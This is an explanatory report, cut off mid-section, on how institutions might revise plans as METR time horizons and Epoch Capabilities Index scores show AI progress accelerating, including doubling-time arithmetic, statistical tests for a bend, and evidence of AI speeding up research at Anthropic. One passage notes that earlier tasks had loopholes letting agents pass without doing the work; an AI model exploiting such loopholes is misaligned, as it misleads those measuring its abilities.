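# How institutions should revise their plans when measured AI progress speeds up

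## What does it mean for AI progress to speed up, and why does it upset plans?

The time horizon of an AI model is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a research non-profit, introduced the measure in March 2025, and its chart of time horizons against release dates has become the usual way to show how fast AI is improving. The horizons of the best models lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where each step up multiplies the value by the same factor, so they double at regular intervals. That interval is the doubling time, and a shorter one means faster progress. A capability trend is such a line, fitted to measured performance and extended forward. Governments, AI companies and other firms use capability trends to decide when they need rules, safeguards, budgets and staff in place,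 so a change in the doubling time moves those dates.

The measured doubling time has already fallen once by enough to matter. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated it at 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Their data ran from GPT-2 in 2019, which had a horizon of two seconds, to OpenAI's o3 in 2025, which had a horizon of 110 minutes. In January 2026, METR (2026) published a second version of the measurement with more long tasks. It gave a doubling time of 131 days, a little over four months, for models released since 2023. By November 2026, four months was the headline rate, as in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

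The shift "from seven months to four" combines two changes. METR's estimate of the doubling time over the whole period since 2019 is about 196 days on both versions of the test. Leaving out the models from before 2023 shortens it to 165 days on the old tasks, and switching to the new tasks shortens it again to 131. So about half of the revision reflects faster recent progress on an unchanged test. The other half comes from changing the test, which lowered the scores of two GPT-4 versions and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt anticipated the first half in August 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated a doubling time of about 210 days from the historical data, 185 from 2024 and 135 from 2025.

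### How METR obtains a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took people seconds, such as identifying which of four files was a shell script. A mid-length task was fixing a bug in a molecular simulation, which took nine minutes, and one of the longest was making a trading program run thirty times faster, which took eight hours. Skilled professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times was used as the length of each task. AI agents, which are models with tools such as a command line, then attempted every task about eight times, and a program scored each run as a success or a failure.

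Agents mostly succeed at short tasks and mostly fail at long ones. To find the point in between, the researchers fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% to near zero as tasks get longer:

p = σ( β × (log h − log t) )

Here t is the human time for the task and p is the predicted chance that the agent succeeds. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and turns zero into one half. Each agent has its own fitted h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply the predicted chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

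*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines the horizon for any success rate q as the human time at which an AI's success curve passes through q. Horizons at 80% are four to six times shorter than at 50%, but they grow at nearly the same rate, doubling every 204 days in the 2025 data. Since a factor of four is two doublings, agents should complete 80% of the time, about two doublings from now, work that they complete half the time today. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives a figure of 14 months for this, with horizons doubling every seven months. If they double every four months, it would take eight.

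A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person new to the project, such as a freelancer, about two hours. It doesn't measure how long an agent works alone, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than a person would. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average across tasks, so the odds on a particular task can be very different. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks of that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks also have clear success criteria that a program can check, which most jobs lack.

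METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the January 2026 task suite, which has few tasks that long. Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that on these tasks some capabilities kept growing exponentially, while models did worse on work that needs judgment. When asked to design new AI evaluations, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

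### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other common yardstick does not rely on human times. It uses benchmarks, or standard tests, but a single benchmark separates models only while they score somewhere in the middle. Two models that both get 0%, or both get 100%, look identical even if their abilities differ. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines about 40 benchmarks. Its statistical model gives each AI model one number for capability, much like a chess rating, and gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, then adjusts all of them until the predicted scores match the real ones. On the resulting scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The AI company Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI, which according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* draws on about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so its scores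 are not directly comparable with the public ones.

An ECI point has no meaning outside the index. Progress on the index is measured in points per year, not as a doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian explain that Epoch can combine many benchmarks because it does not tie capability to an outside unit, but that this makes the index harder to interpret. Time horizons, measured in hours, are easier to understand but are also misleading. Nguyen and Fithian find that raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for an AI than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

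Both measures show AI progress speeding up in 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would take two and a half years to cover at the earlier rate and 16 months at the later one. Epoch AI also finds a 40% acceleration on METR's measure, which it dates to October 2024.

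### A jump, a steeper line, or growth that keeps getting faster

A surprisingly strong new model can mean several things for the trend. Picture the ECI, or the logarithm of the time horizon, plotted against time. In a one-time jump the line shifts upwards and then continues at its old slope. In a steeper but steady trend the slope rises once and stays there. In growth that keeps getting faster the slope goes on rising, and the doubling time falls again and again. (Exponential growth in the horizon is not acceleration in any of these senses. It is the ordinary straight line, with a constant doubling time.)

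The fullest comparison of these shapes is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). Epoch fitted eight curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted the results of later models left out of the fit. On the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The line for reasoning models began with a one-time jump and rose two to three times as steeply. The fourth measure, a machine-learning test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

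Epoch AI could not rule out that progress will keep accelerating. Several curves that keep bending upwards predicted nearly as well on individual measures, and one of the candidates, a hyperbola, reaches infinity on a finite date. Still, the ECI frontier has advanced in a straight line since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, at 14 points a year by Epoch's count, against 6 for non-reasoning models. That favours a steeper but steady trend as the working description of 2024 and 2025.

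The shapes are much harder to tell apart when there is only one new model. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, stood well above the earlier ECI trend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives several possible explanations. The rise would be a jump if Anthropic had simply caught up after lagging on the index, or had spent an unusually large amount of computation on one training run, which brings future progress forward without raising the later rate. The acceleration would continue if models were learning general skills that compound, or if AI were making Anthropic's researchers much more productive. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* leans towards extra computation as the explanation and says later models may fall back to a slower pace. How long it takes to tell these explanations apart depends on how reliable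 the measurements are, which the next section discusses.

### Forecasts, plans and commitments

A forecast is a statement about what will happen and when. A plan is a set of intended actions with dates, which its owner can change. A commitment is a promise that other people rely on, so changing it means losing trust, money or legal standing. All three depend on an assumed pace of AI progress, which is easiest to see in a forecast.

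Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted on 14 January 2026 that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The longest at the time was about five hours, so Cotra was assuming 2.3 doublings in eleven and a half months, or one about every five months, which is somewhat faster than the long-run rate. On that path, a 12-hour model was due in late July. By early March, METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The interval was very wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra said publicly that the forecast had been much too conservative. A forecaster needs to do little more than that to revise a prediction.

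Plans usually assume a pace of AI progress without stating it. Suppose a firm fixes a three-year budget for training its staff to work with AI tools. Over those three years, the tools' horizon grows about 35-fold if it doubles every seven months, and 512-fold if it doubles every four. Neither number appears in the budget, but a three-year term only makes sense for some rates of change. Institutions can also read too much into a measured pace. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that chief executives have radically shifted strategy in the belief that AI may replace whole departments, and points out that METR's chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can displace. Those executives applied a doubling time for software tasks to decisions about staffing.

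The dates and thresholds in commitments rest on unstated assumptions about the pace of AI progress. Kwa and colleagues note that many leading AI developers have committed to using measures of specific capabilities to decide which safeguards their models need. A developer that promises to have a safeguard ready before its models cross a threshold assumes it can build the safeguard in time. A regulator that promises an annual review assumes that one review can cover a year's progress. If the pace doubles, the regulator can hold its review every January as promised and still be badly out of date by June.

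### The arithmetic of remaining time

Suppose the best models now have a horizon of h hours and an institution needs to be ready before they reach H. The number of doublings in between, n, and the time remaining, T, are

n = log₂(H / h)  and  T = n × D

where D is the doubling time. From one working day (8 hours) to one working month (167 hours) the horizon must grow about 21-fold, which is 4.4 doublings. At seven months each they take about 31 months; at four months, 17.5. The last column below uses the 89 days that METR found for models released since 2024.

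| Horizon to reach, from 8 hours | Doublings | At 7 months | At 4 months | At 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 2.3 | 16 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| Working month (167 hours) | 4.4 | 31 months | 17.5 months | 13 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 8.0 | 56 months | 32 months | 23 months |

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend line to the same milestones and describes the resulting dates as an extrapolation that holds if the trend continues. The same caveat applies to the dates given here. Kwa and colleagues made the same calculation in 2025. Their central date for a one-month horizon was mid-2029 on the long-run trend, but as early as the start of 2027 when they used only models from 2024 and 2025.

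The time left before AI reaches any target shrinks in proportion to the doubling time, so a fall from seven months to four removes 43% of it. The loss is larger for longer tasks, at about 7 months of preparation for tasks that take a working week, 13 for a working month and 24 for a working year.

An institution that notices the speed-up late has even less time to respond. If it starts at a horizon of 8 hours, assumes a doubling time of seven months and checks again after a year, it expects to find a horizon of about 26 hours, with almost 19 months left before the horizon reaches a working month. If the true doubling time was four months all along, it finds a horizon of 64 hours and has five and a half months left. Whether that is enough depends on its lead time, the time it needs to put a measure in place after deciding to.

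Errors in the level of the horizon matter less as progress speeds up. Kwa and colleagues allow that their absolute measurements could be off by a factor of 10. That is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at the old pace and only 13 at the new one. The growth rate matters more, and fortunately it is the steadier of the two estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times moved by less than 10% across variations of the analysis, while the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3.

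The other shapes change the sum in their own ways. A one-time jump worth one doubling takes a single doubling time off the wait, so at the old pace the working month arrives after about 24 months instead of 31, and nothing else changes. For growth that keeps getting faster, suppose the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes a fraction r of the time of the one before. The remaining time is then

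T = D × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

With r at 0.9, the forecast reaches a working month after about 26 months. That looks milder than a switch to a steady four-month doubling time, but the doubling time keeps shrinking, and on paper infinitely many doublings fit within 70 months. No real quantity does that, so planners shouldn't rely on such a curve for dates that far out.

Reviews follow the same logic. If an institution reviews its plans every R months, the horizon grows between reviews by a factor of

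G = 2^(R / D)

With yearly reviews that is 3.3-fold at a seven-month doubling time and 8-fold at four. To keep growth between reviews where it was, the interval has to shrink in the same proportion as the doubling time:

new R = old R × (new D / old D)

If the doubling time of the horizon falls from seven months to four, an annual review has to take place roughly every seven months to keep up. After a one-time jump, the institution needs one extra review and can then return to its yearly schedule. If growth keeps getting faster, no fixed interval works. For example, if the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 0.9 times as long as the one before, holding growth between reviews to 3.3-fold requires successive intervals of 11.6, 9.7 and 8.1 months. In that case, the institution would do better to schedule reviews by doublings of the horizon than by the calendar.

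## How can anyone tell that a trend has really sped up?

Moving an annual review to every seven months takes money and staff time, so an institution needs to know that the doubling time has really fallen. A published doubling time can fall because AI models started improving faster, or because researchers changed the tasks, fitted the trend line from a later year or altered the statistics. METR's estimate moved for all of these reasons between 2025 and 2026, and METR published enough detail to separate their effects.

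### What moved METR's estimate

| What METR did | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|
| Added the models released later in 2025 | 207 days | 196 days |
| Started the line in 2023 instead of 2019 | 196 days | 165 days |
| Moved from version 1.0 of its task suite to version 1.1 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026 | 131 days | about 137 days |

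The last figure is a rough calculation; the others are METR's own.

Adding the newer models barely changed the long-run trend line. Starting the line in 2023 changed it more, giving a doubling time of 165 days instead of 196. But METR's interval for the 165-day estimate is 129 to 211 days, which includes 196, so the data from the original tasks alone could not rule out that the pace had stayed the same.

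METR then revised its task suite, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing the definition or the human time of another 53, for a total of 228. Most of the removed or altered tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let an agent pass without doing the work. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. On the new suite, two versions of GPT-4 from 2023 scored 35% and 57% lower than before, while GPT-5 scored 55% higher and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 11% higher. Lower scores for the older models and higher scores for the newer ones made the trend steeper, even though the models had not changed.

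METR considers the new suite better, but thinks its tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things. METR also re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models and fitted the new trend to 11 record-setting models instead of 17. The new interval, 107 to 161 days, overlaps heavily with the old one.

METR changed the software that runs the tests at the same time, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, an open-source framework built by the UK AI Security Institute. On the new tasks the switch hardly mattered, with o3's horizon at 116 minutes under one and 119 under the other. But reruns are noisy, and on the old tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes with Vivaria and 164 with Inspect.

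The March correction had the opposite effect. Until 3 March 2026, the calculation that fits each model's success curve penalized large values of the slope β. This common technique, called regularization, keeps estimates from becoming extreme. METR (2026) explains that the penalty made every curve slightly too shallow. This moved the point where the curve crosses 50% towards longer tasks for strong models and shorter tasks for weak ones.

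Removing the penalty lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. At one doubling every 131 days, there were seven and a half doublings between the releases of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, so the mistake had shortened the estimated doubling time by around 5%. This exaggerated the speed-up but was too small to have created it.

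### Where the test runs out

A test saturates when the best models pass nearly everything in it. METR's suite was close to that point by spring 2026. METR added Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that interval is 2.7 doublings above the bottom, or about a year of progress if the horizon doubles every 131 days.

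An estimate that wide cannot settle how fast horizons are growing. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025. A seven-month doubling time from there gives about 9 hours by early May, and a 131-day doubling time gives about 13. Both figures fall within the interval, though 9 hours is only just inside it.

METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours on the same day. The suite has no task longer than 30 hours, and METR has timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It uses estimates for the rest, and it finds that one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of four.

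Near the edge of the suite, a better record can produce a shorter horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but it sometimes failed tasks that take a person only a few minutes. When METR changed the record to show success on every task under 15 minutes and refitted the curve, the horizon fell to 9 hours. The failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length.

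A few tasks can move the result just as far. When METR left out the tasks whose text is public, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. That is about three-quarters of a doubling, or three months of progress at the 131-day pace. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks on which the model did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate.

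Having so few tasks also makes the chart easy to push upwards. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the length range that mattered for the leading models of the time, so one or two extra successes raise the horizon significantly. Most of those tasks were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning engineering, which AI companies train on anyway because they want models that are good at them. The horizon can therefore rise quickly even if no company is aiming at METR's chart, while models may improve more slowly at other kinds of work.

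Errors that affect every model equally move the trend line up or down without changing its slope, which is why ErnestScribbler found doubling times much steadier than the horizons themselves. Errors that grow with task length do change the slope, and known candidates could make it either too steep or too shallow. METR points out that the longest task times in a noisy list are probably overestimates, which makes the newest models look better than they are. One of METR's attempts to remove this noise lowered the top horizons by about 30%, although anything from 0 to 60% was possible. ErnestScribbler notes that the error could also run the other way. If METR's strongest engineers attempted its hardest tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and so are the newest models' horizons. Checking this would require data that METR has not released.

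The starting year matters for a similar reason. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, so a trend line that starts with GPT-4 begins with about three doublings that required little real improvement. This makes progress in 2023 and 2024 look faster than it was. The effect cannot explain the growth in 2025, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already reached an hour by February of that year. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

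### Why measurement keeps getting harder

A saturated test needs longer tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues added them in November 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, The Information reported that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time was roughly 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That looks like another drop from 131 days, but it is within the interval of 107 to 161 days that METR gave in January, and METR had changed the tasks again.

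Longer tasks take more work to calibrate. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so a 40-hour task takes 160 hours of skilled work to time, or roughly one person's working month. Running a new model through the suite takes at least a week or two, and METR does not have the capacity to test every model. In May 2026, its list of recent models without a time horizon included GPT-5.5, whose Pro version had set a new record on the ECI in April. Because the chart has so few points, leaving out one record-holder can change the slope of the trend.

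The other difficulty is that the work that remains hard for AI is also hard to score. A program can check whether code runs, but people have to judge whether a research direction was a good choice, and they may take a long time to find out. Newsroom America reports that models also did worse than people in a test of scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best where a computer can recognise success. Tests that a computer can mark therefore cover the kind of work in which AI is improving fastest, and a doubling time measured on them may be too short for other kinds of work.

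### Does the line really bend?

Even if the tasks stay fixed and the scores are sound, a steeper recent stretch may be ordinary scatter rather than a change of pace. A line with a bend always fits the data at least as well as a straight one, because a straight line is a bent line whose two slopes are equal. So a closer fit doesn't show that the pace changed unless the improvement is large enough to justify the extra parameters.

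One common way to set that price is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which Epoch AI uses to decide whether a bent line deserves its bend:

BIC = n × ln(S / n) + k × ln(n)

Here n is the number of models in the fit, S is the sum of the squared distances between the points and the line, and k is the number of quantities the fit can adjust. The fit with the lowest score is preferred. A straight line has two adjustable quantities, its level and its slope. A line with one bend has four, because it also has a second slope and a date for the bend. With 11 models, the number of record-setters in METR's new fit, adding the bend has to cut S by about 35% to score lower than the straight line. With 40 models, a 17% cut is enough.

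Short series make slopes uncertain as well. If the points scatter around the line by a typical amount s, the uncertainty of the fitted slope is roughly

s × √12 / (L × √n)

where L is the length of the period. Fitting only the most recent half of the data halves L and roughly halves n, which makes the slope almost three times as uncertain. The latest stretch is what planners most want to know about, and it is also the one the data describe worst.

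Epoch AI found the 90% speed-up in the best ECI score by fitting a broken line, which put the bend in April 2024. That date is less reliable than the finding that progress sped up. The best score had barely risen in the preceding year, from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 126.6 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, so the fit may count the recovery from this lull as part of the acceleration. April 2024 is also five months before the first reasoning models, which Epoch AI considers the likely driver, and six months before the bend it found in METR's series.

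Epoch AI's second method compares eight curves by how well they forecast. Epoch AI fitted the curves to the first few models, measured each curve's error on the models released later, then added one more model to the fit and repeated the process until it had used all the data. A curve that bends to follow noise in the early data does badly on this test, because that noise doesn't help predict later models. Epoch chose its main measure, the error over the following six months, in advance. It then dropped observations to see whether the ranking held, and kept every curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Several curves survived on each measure, so Epoch could say that progress had sped up but not exactly how fast it was now going.

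When companies release models more often, the chart has more record-setting points in the same period, and that alone can look like faster progress. Epoch also checked for this effect by preparing the data in four ways, two of which use daily values of the best score so far. Its main conclusions held in all four.

Of the four measures, only WeirdML, the machine-learning test that restricts attempts and tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch gives two possible reasons. Companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on working under such tight limits, so WeirdML may show how fast AI improves without that training. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, and a series that short could easily fail to show an acceleration. The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on programming and mathematics tasks, where computers can check the answers.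 Together they are good evidence that AI progress on that kind of work sped up in 2024, but weak evidence of a broader speedup.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used artificial data to test how soon a bend in the trend could be noticed. The statistical method behind the ECI could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months. The simulation had one clean bend, though, and the paper notes that a real acceleration might come on gradually. The record so far is less encouraging, since Epoch AI's finding of a bend in April 2024 uses scores that run into December 2025, twenty months later.

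### Was there another speed-up in 2026?

The newest results still fit the trend that Epoch AI found in the best ECI scores since September 2024, a straight line rising 14 points a year. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 that month, so the trend gives about 165 two years later. Lee reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, the leader at the time, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

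Other evidence, mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), points to a sharp acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the assessment's key evidence. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI means recursive self-improvement), the assessment's central estimate is that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times.

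The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns Anthropic's models and the other the best model from any company. The scores that Epoch AI publishes allow a rough comparison, in ECI points a year:

| Whose best model | February 2024 to autumn 2025 | Autumn 2025 to 9 June 2026 | Autumn 2025 to 1 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | 13 | 22 | 19 |
| Any company's | 15 | 18 | 15 |

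If the count stops in June, Anthropic's pace rose by about 70% and the industry's by about 20%. If it stops in August, Anthropic's pace rose by about 45% and the industry's did not rise. The June count ends on the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which set a record that no model had beaten by August. Stopping on the day of a record always overstates the pace, because it leaves out the wait for the next one.

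Some of Anthropic's fast progress was also catching up, since its best model was about three points behind the leader in autumn 2025 and in the lead by June. The margin of error on Claude Fable 5's score runs from 159 to 166, which alone would allow a pace for Anthropic of 18 to 27 points a year up to June. Epoch's table also leaves out Claude Mythos Preview, so the true record may have moved earlier than these figures show. Based on public scores, a further speed-up at Anthropic is likely, but its size is uncertain. The evidence that the whole frontier sped up again is weak.

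Comparisons like these only work within a single version of the index. Each time Epoch adds models and benchmarks, it re-estimates every score except two fixed ones, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In an earlier version, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0. In a later one, GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead, 153.3 to 153.1. The score of Llama 3-70B, an open model from 2024, rose 3.4 points even though the model hadn't changed. At 14 points a year, one point equals about 26 days of progress, so someone who compares a new score with one saved a year ago can easily mistake a re-estimate for a few months of progress.

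*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from ECI scores with horizons from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is not very surprising, since METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's line would predict, which is a bigger problem for the trend.

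Four months at one company is a short series, with the same weaknesses as any other. Naam's benchmark figures are converted from one index to another, which adds a further source of error. Naam also responds to the objection that some of the real tasks may be impossible for any agent, which would hold down an 80% horizon however good the models became.

Epoch AI ran a smaller test on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The test measured ability on a single date, so it can't show how fast ability is improving. That would require repeated tests on the same tasks.

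### Checks for a claimed acceleration

A planner who reads that AI progress has sped up can run through these checks before changing any dates:

- Find the doubling time on unchanged tasks. If the speed-up appears only on the new tasks, treat the result as a fresh baseline.
- See whether the new rate lies inside the old rate's interval. METR's 131 days did, so it was a reason to look harder and not yet proof of a change.
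- Remove the newest model and fit the line again. If the speed-up disappears, it depends on one release, and the next release or two will show whether it was a jump.
- Compare the leading model with the hardest tasks in the test. On METR's January suite, ignore differences between models above 16 hours.
- Ask whether the bent line predicted later models better than a straight one did. A closer fit to the data that produced it doesn't count.
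- Check whose progress the line follows, when it ends and whether all the scores come from one version of the index.
- Look for the same speed-up in a different kind of work, preferably work that people have to judge. If it shows up only in coding and mathematics, revise the plans that depend on coding and mathematics first.

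## Is AI speeding up its own development, and how strong is the evidence?

Public scores suggest that Anthropic's models began to improve faster in late 2025, but scores alone can't show why. One possible reason is that AI now does part of the research that produces better AI. Anthropic let METR look for evidence of this inside the company, and METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026.

A small team spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, studying whether Anthropic's capabilities had begun to grow faster and, if so, how much of the change came from AI. The team reviewed benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and it interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models (Chan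 and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

### How much faster Anthropic is moving

METR's main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR fitted one line to the scores of Anthropic's models before October 2025 and another to the scores since then. Globaia, which publishes charts of AI progress, gives the slopes as about 15 points a year before and 29 after. The ratio is 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani quote METR's summary that Anthropic made about as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

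That interval covers the scatter of the points but not the choices made in fitting the lines. Lorica reports that the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. The result also depends heavily on where the bend is placed. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the testing document published with the model), Anthropic placed the bend at the release of Claude Opus 4.5 and found a speed-up of 1.9 times. With the bend at the release of Claude Opus 4.6, ten weeks later, the speed-up was 4.3 times, because the second line was then fitted to very few models.

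Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's own estimate, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, was about 1.7. METR's estimate is higher mainly because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

The ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR adds other companies' models to the trend. Globaia gives METR's two interpretations. If Anthropic trailed the frontier in 2025, some of its gain was catching up, and 1.4 is closer to the truth. If other companies had tuned their earlier models more heavily to these benchmarks, those models' scores were too high, and 1.4 is too low. Subtracting the roughly three points by which Anthropic trailed in autumn 2025 lowers the ratio to about 1.7, assuming that a point means roughly the same on the public index and the AECI. So catching up explains part of the drop to 1.4, but probably not all of it.

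### Why the cause matters to a planner

A gain from one unusually large training run, or from a discovery that Anthropic can't repeat, would be a one-time jump. If the gain came from AI doing research, the faster pace should last as long as AI keeps helping. It may increase, because each better model helps researchers build the next one faster.

A jump and a faster pace could also occur together. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before. If the old pace was 15 points a year, the new one is about 24. The table shows how long the AECI would take to gain 20 or 40 more points in each case.

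| What happened | Points a year from now on | Time to gain 20 points | Time to gain 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time jump, then the old pace | 15 | 16 months | 32 months |
| Jump, then a steeper line | 24 | 10 months | 20 months |
| Steady faster pace | 29 | 8 months | 17 months |
| Pace that doubles every year | 29, rising | 7 months | 12 months |

For something 20 points away, the last three rows differ by only three months, so what matters most is whether the old pace returns. At 40 points, it also matters whether the gain compounds. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled compounding gains. According to Globaia, in that model 2027 brings as much progress as four to five years at the old pace, compared with two years' worth if today's pace holds.

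### Did people or AI cause the speed-up?

Anthropic initially reported, in the Mythos Preview system card, that it had interviewed the researchers involved and was confident that the gains it could identify came from human research. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, scored on the earlier trend line, as one would expect if Mythos Preview had been a one-off.

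The 2024 acceleration, which Epoch AI links to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, also happened without much help from AI. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), the researcher Tom Davidson similarly attributes some of the recent gain to progress having become easier, giving reinforcement learning as an example, rather than to more research effort.

A larger training run is the least likely explanation. Chan and Huamani report that METR could "confidently" rule out growth in training compute as the cause. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, has since given this some public support in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing that better algorithms have dominated recent gains in capability. Kaplan adds that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that outside estimates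 of its training compute have typically been too high. Mythos Preview could be an exception, since Kaplan's statement covers only most of the models.

A one-time jump alone no longer fits the data either. Mowshowitz argues that the scores of the unreleased models rule out a single step at Mythos Preview with no change of pace, though the public models alone could be read that way. dprkay agrees that METR has rebutted this explanation, and expects that using Mythos Preview internally sped up Anthropic's later work. The remaining disagreement is about how much each cause contributed to the faster pace.

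METR tentatively estimates that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026. It thinks other causes probably played a larger role in late 2025. This is compatible with Anthropic's account in April, since people could have produced the first gains and AI most of the later ones. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI provides 80% of the increase, AI alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast as before. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% estimate, so outsiders can't examine them.

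The present speed-up may not compound. Davidson breaks the loop into three stages. Better models have to provide more research labour, the extra labour has to increase total research effort, and the extra effort has to produce better models. Davidson finds the first stage much stronger than expected, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in labour. On the second stage, the evidence has ruled out only the strictest view, that a shortage of computing power for experiments would make extra labour useless. Such a shortage could still slow progress later. Some algorithms may also work only in larger models, in which case researchers couldn't discover them without larger training runs.

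METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. But Globaia reports that METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and METR acknowledges that it may have missed some. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic researchers told METR that they see "signs of life" in this area.

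### How much help would researchers need?

If AI is doubling the pace of progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than two times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The estimate takes four steps:

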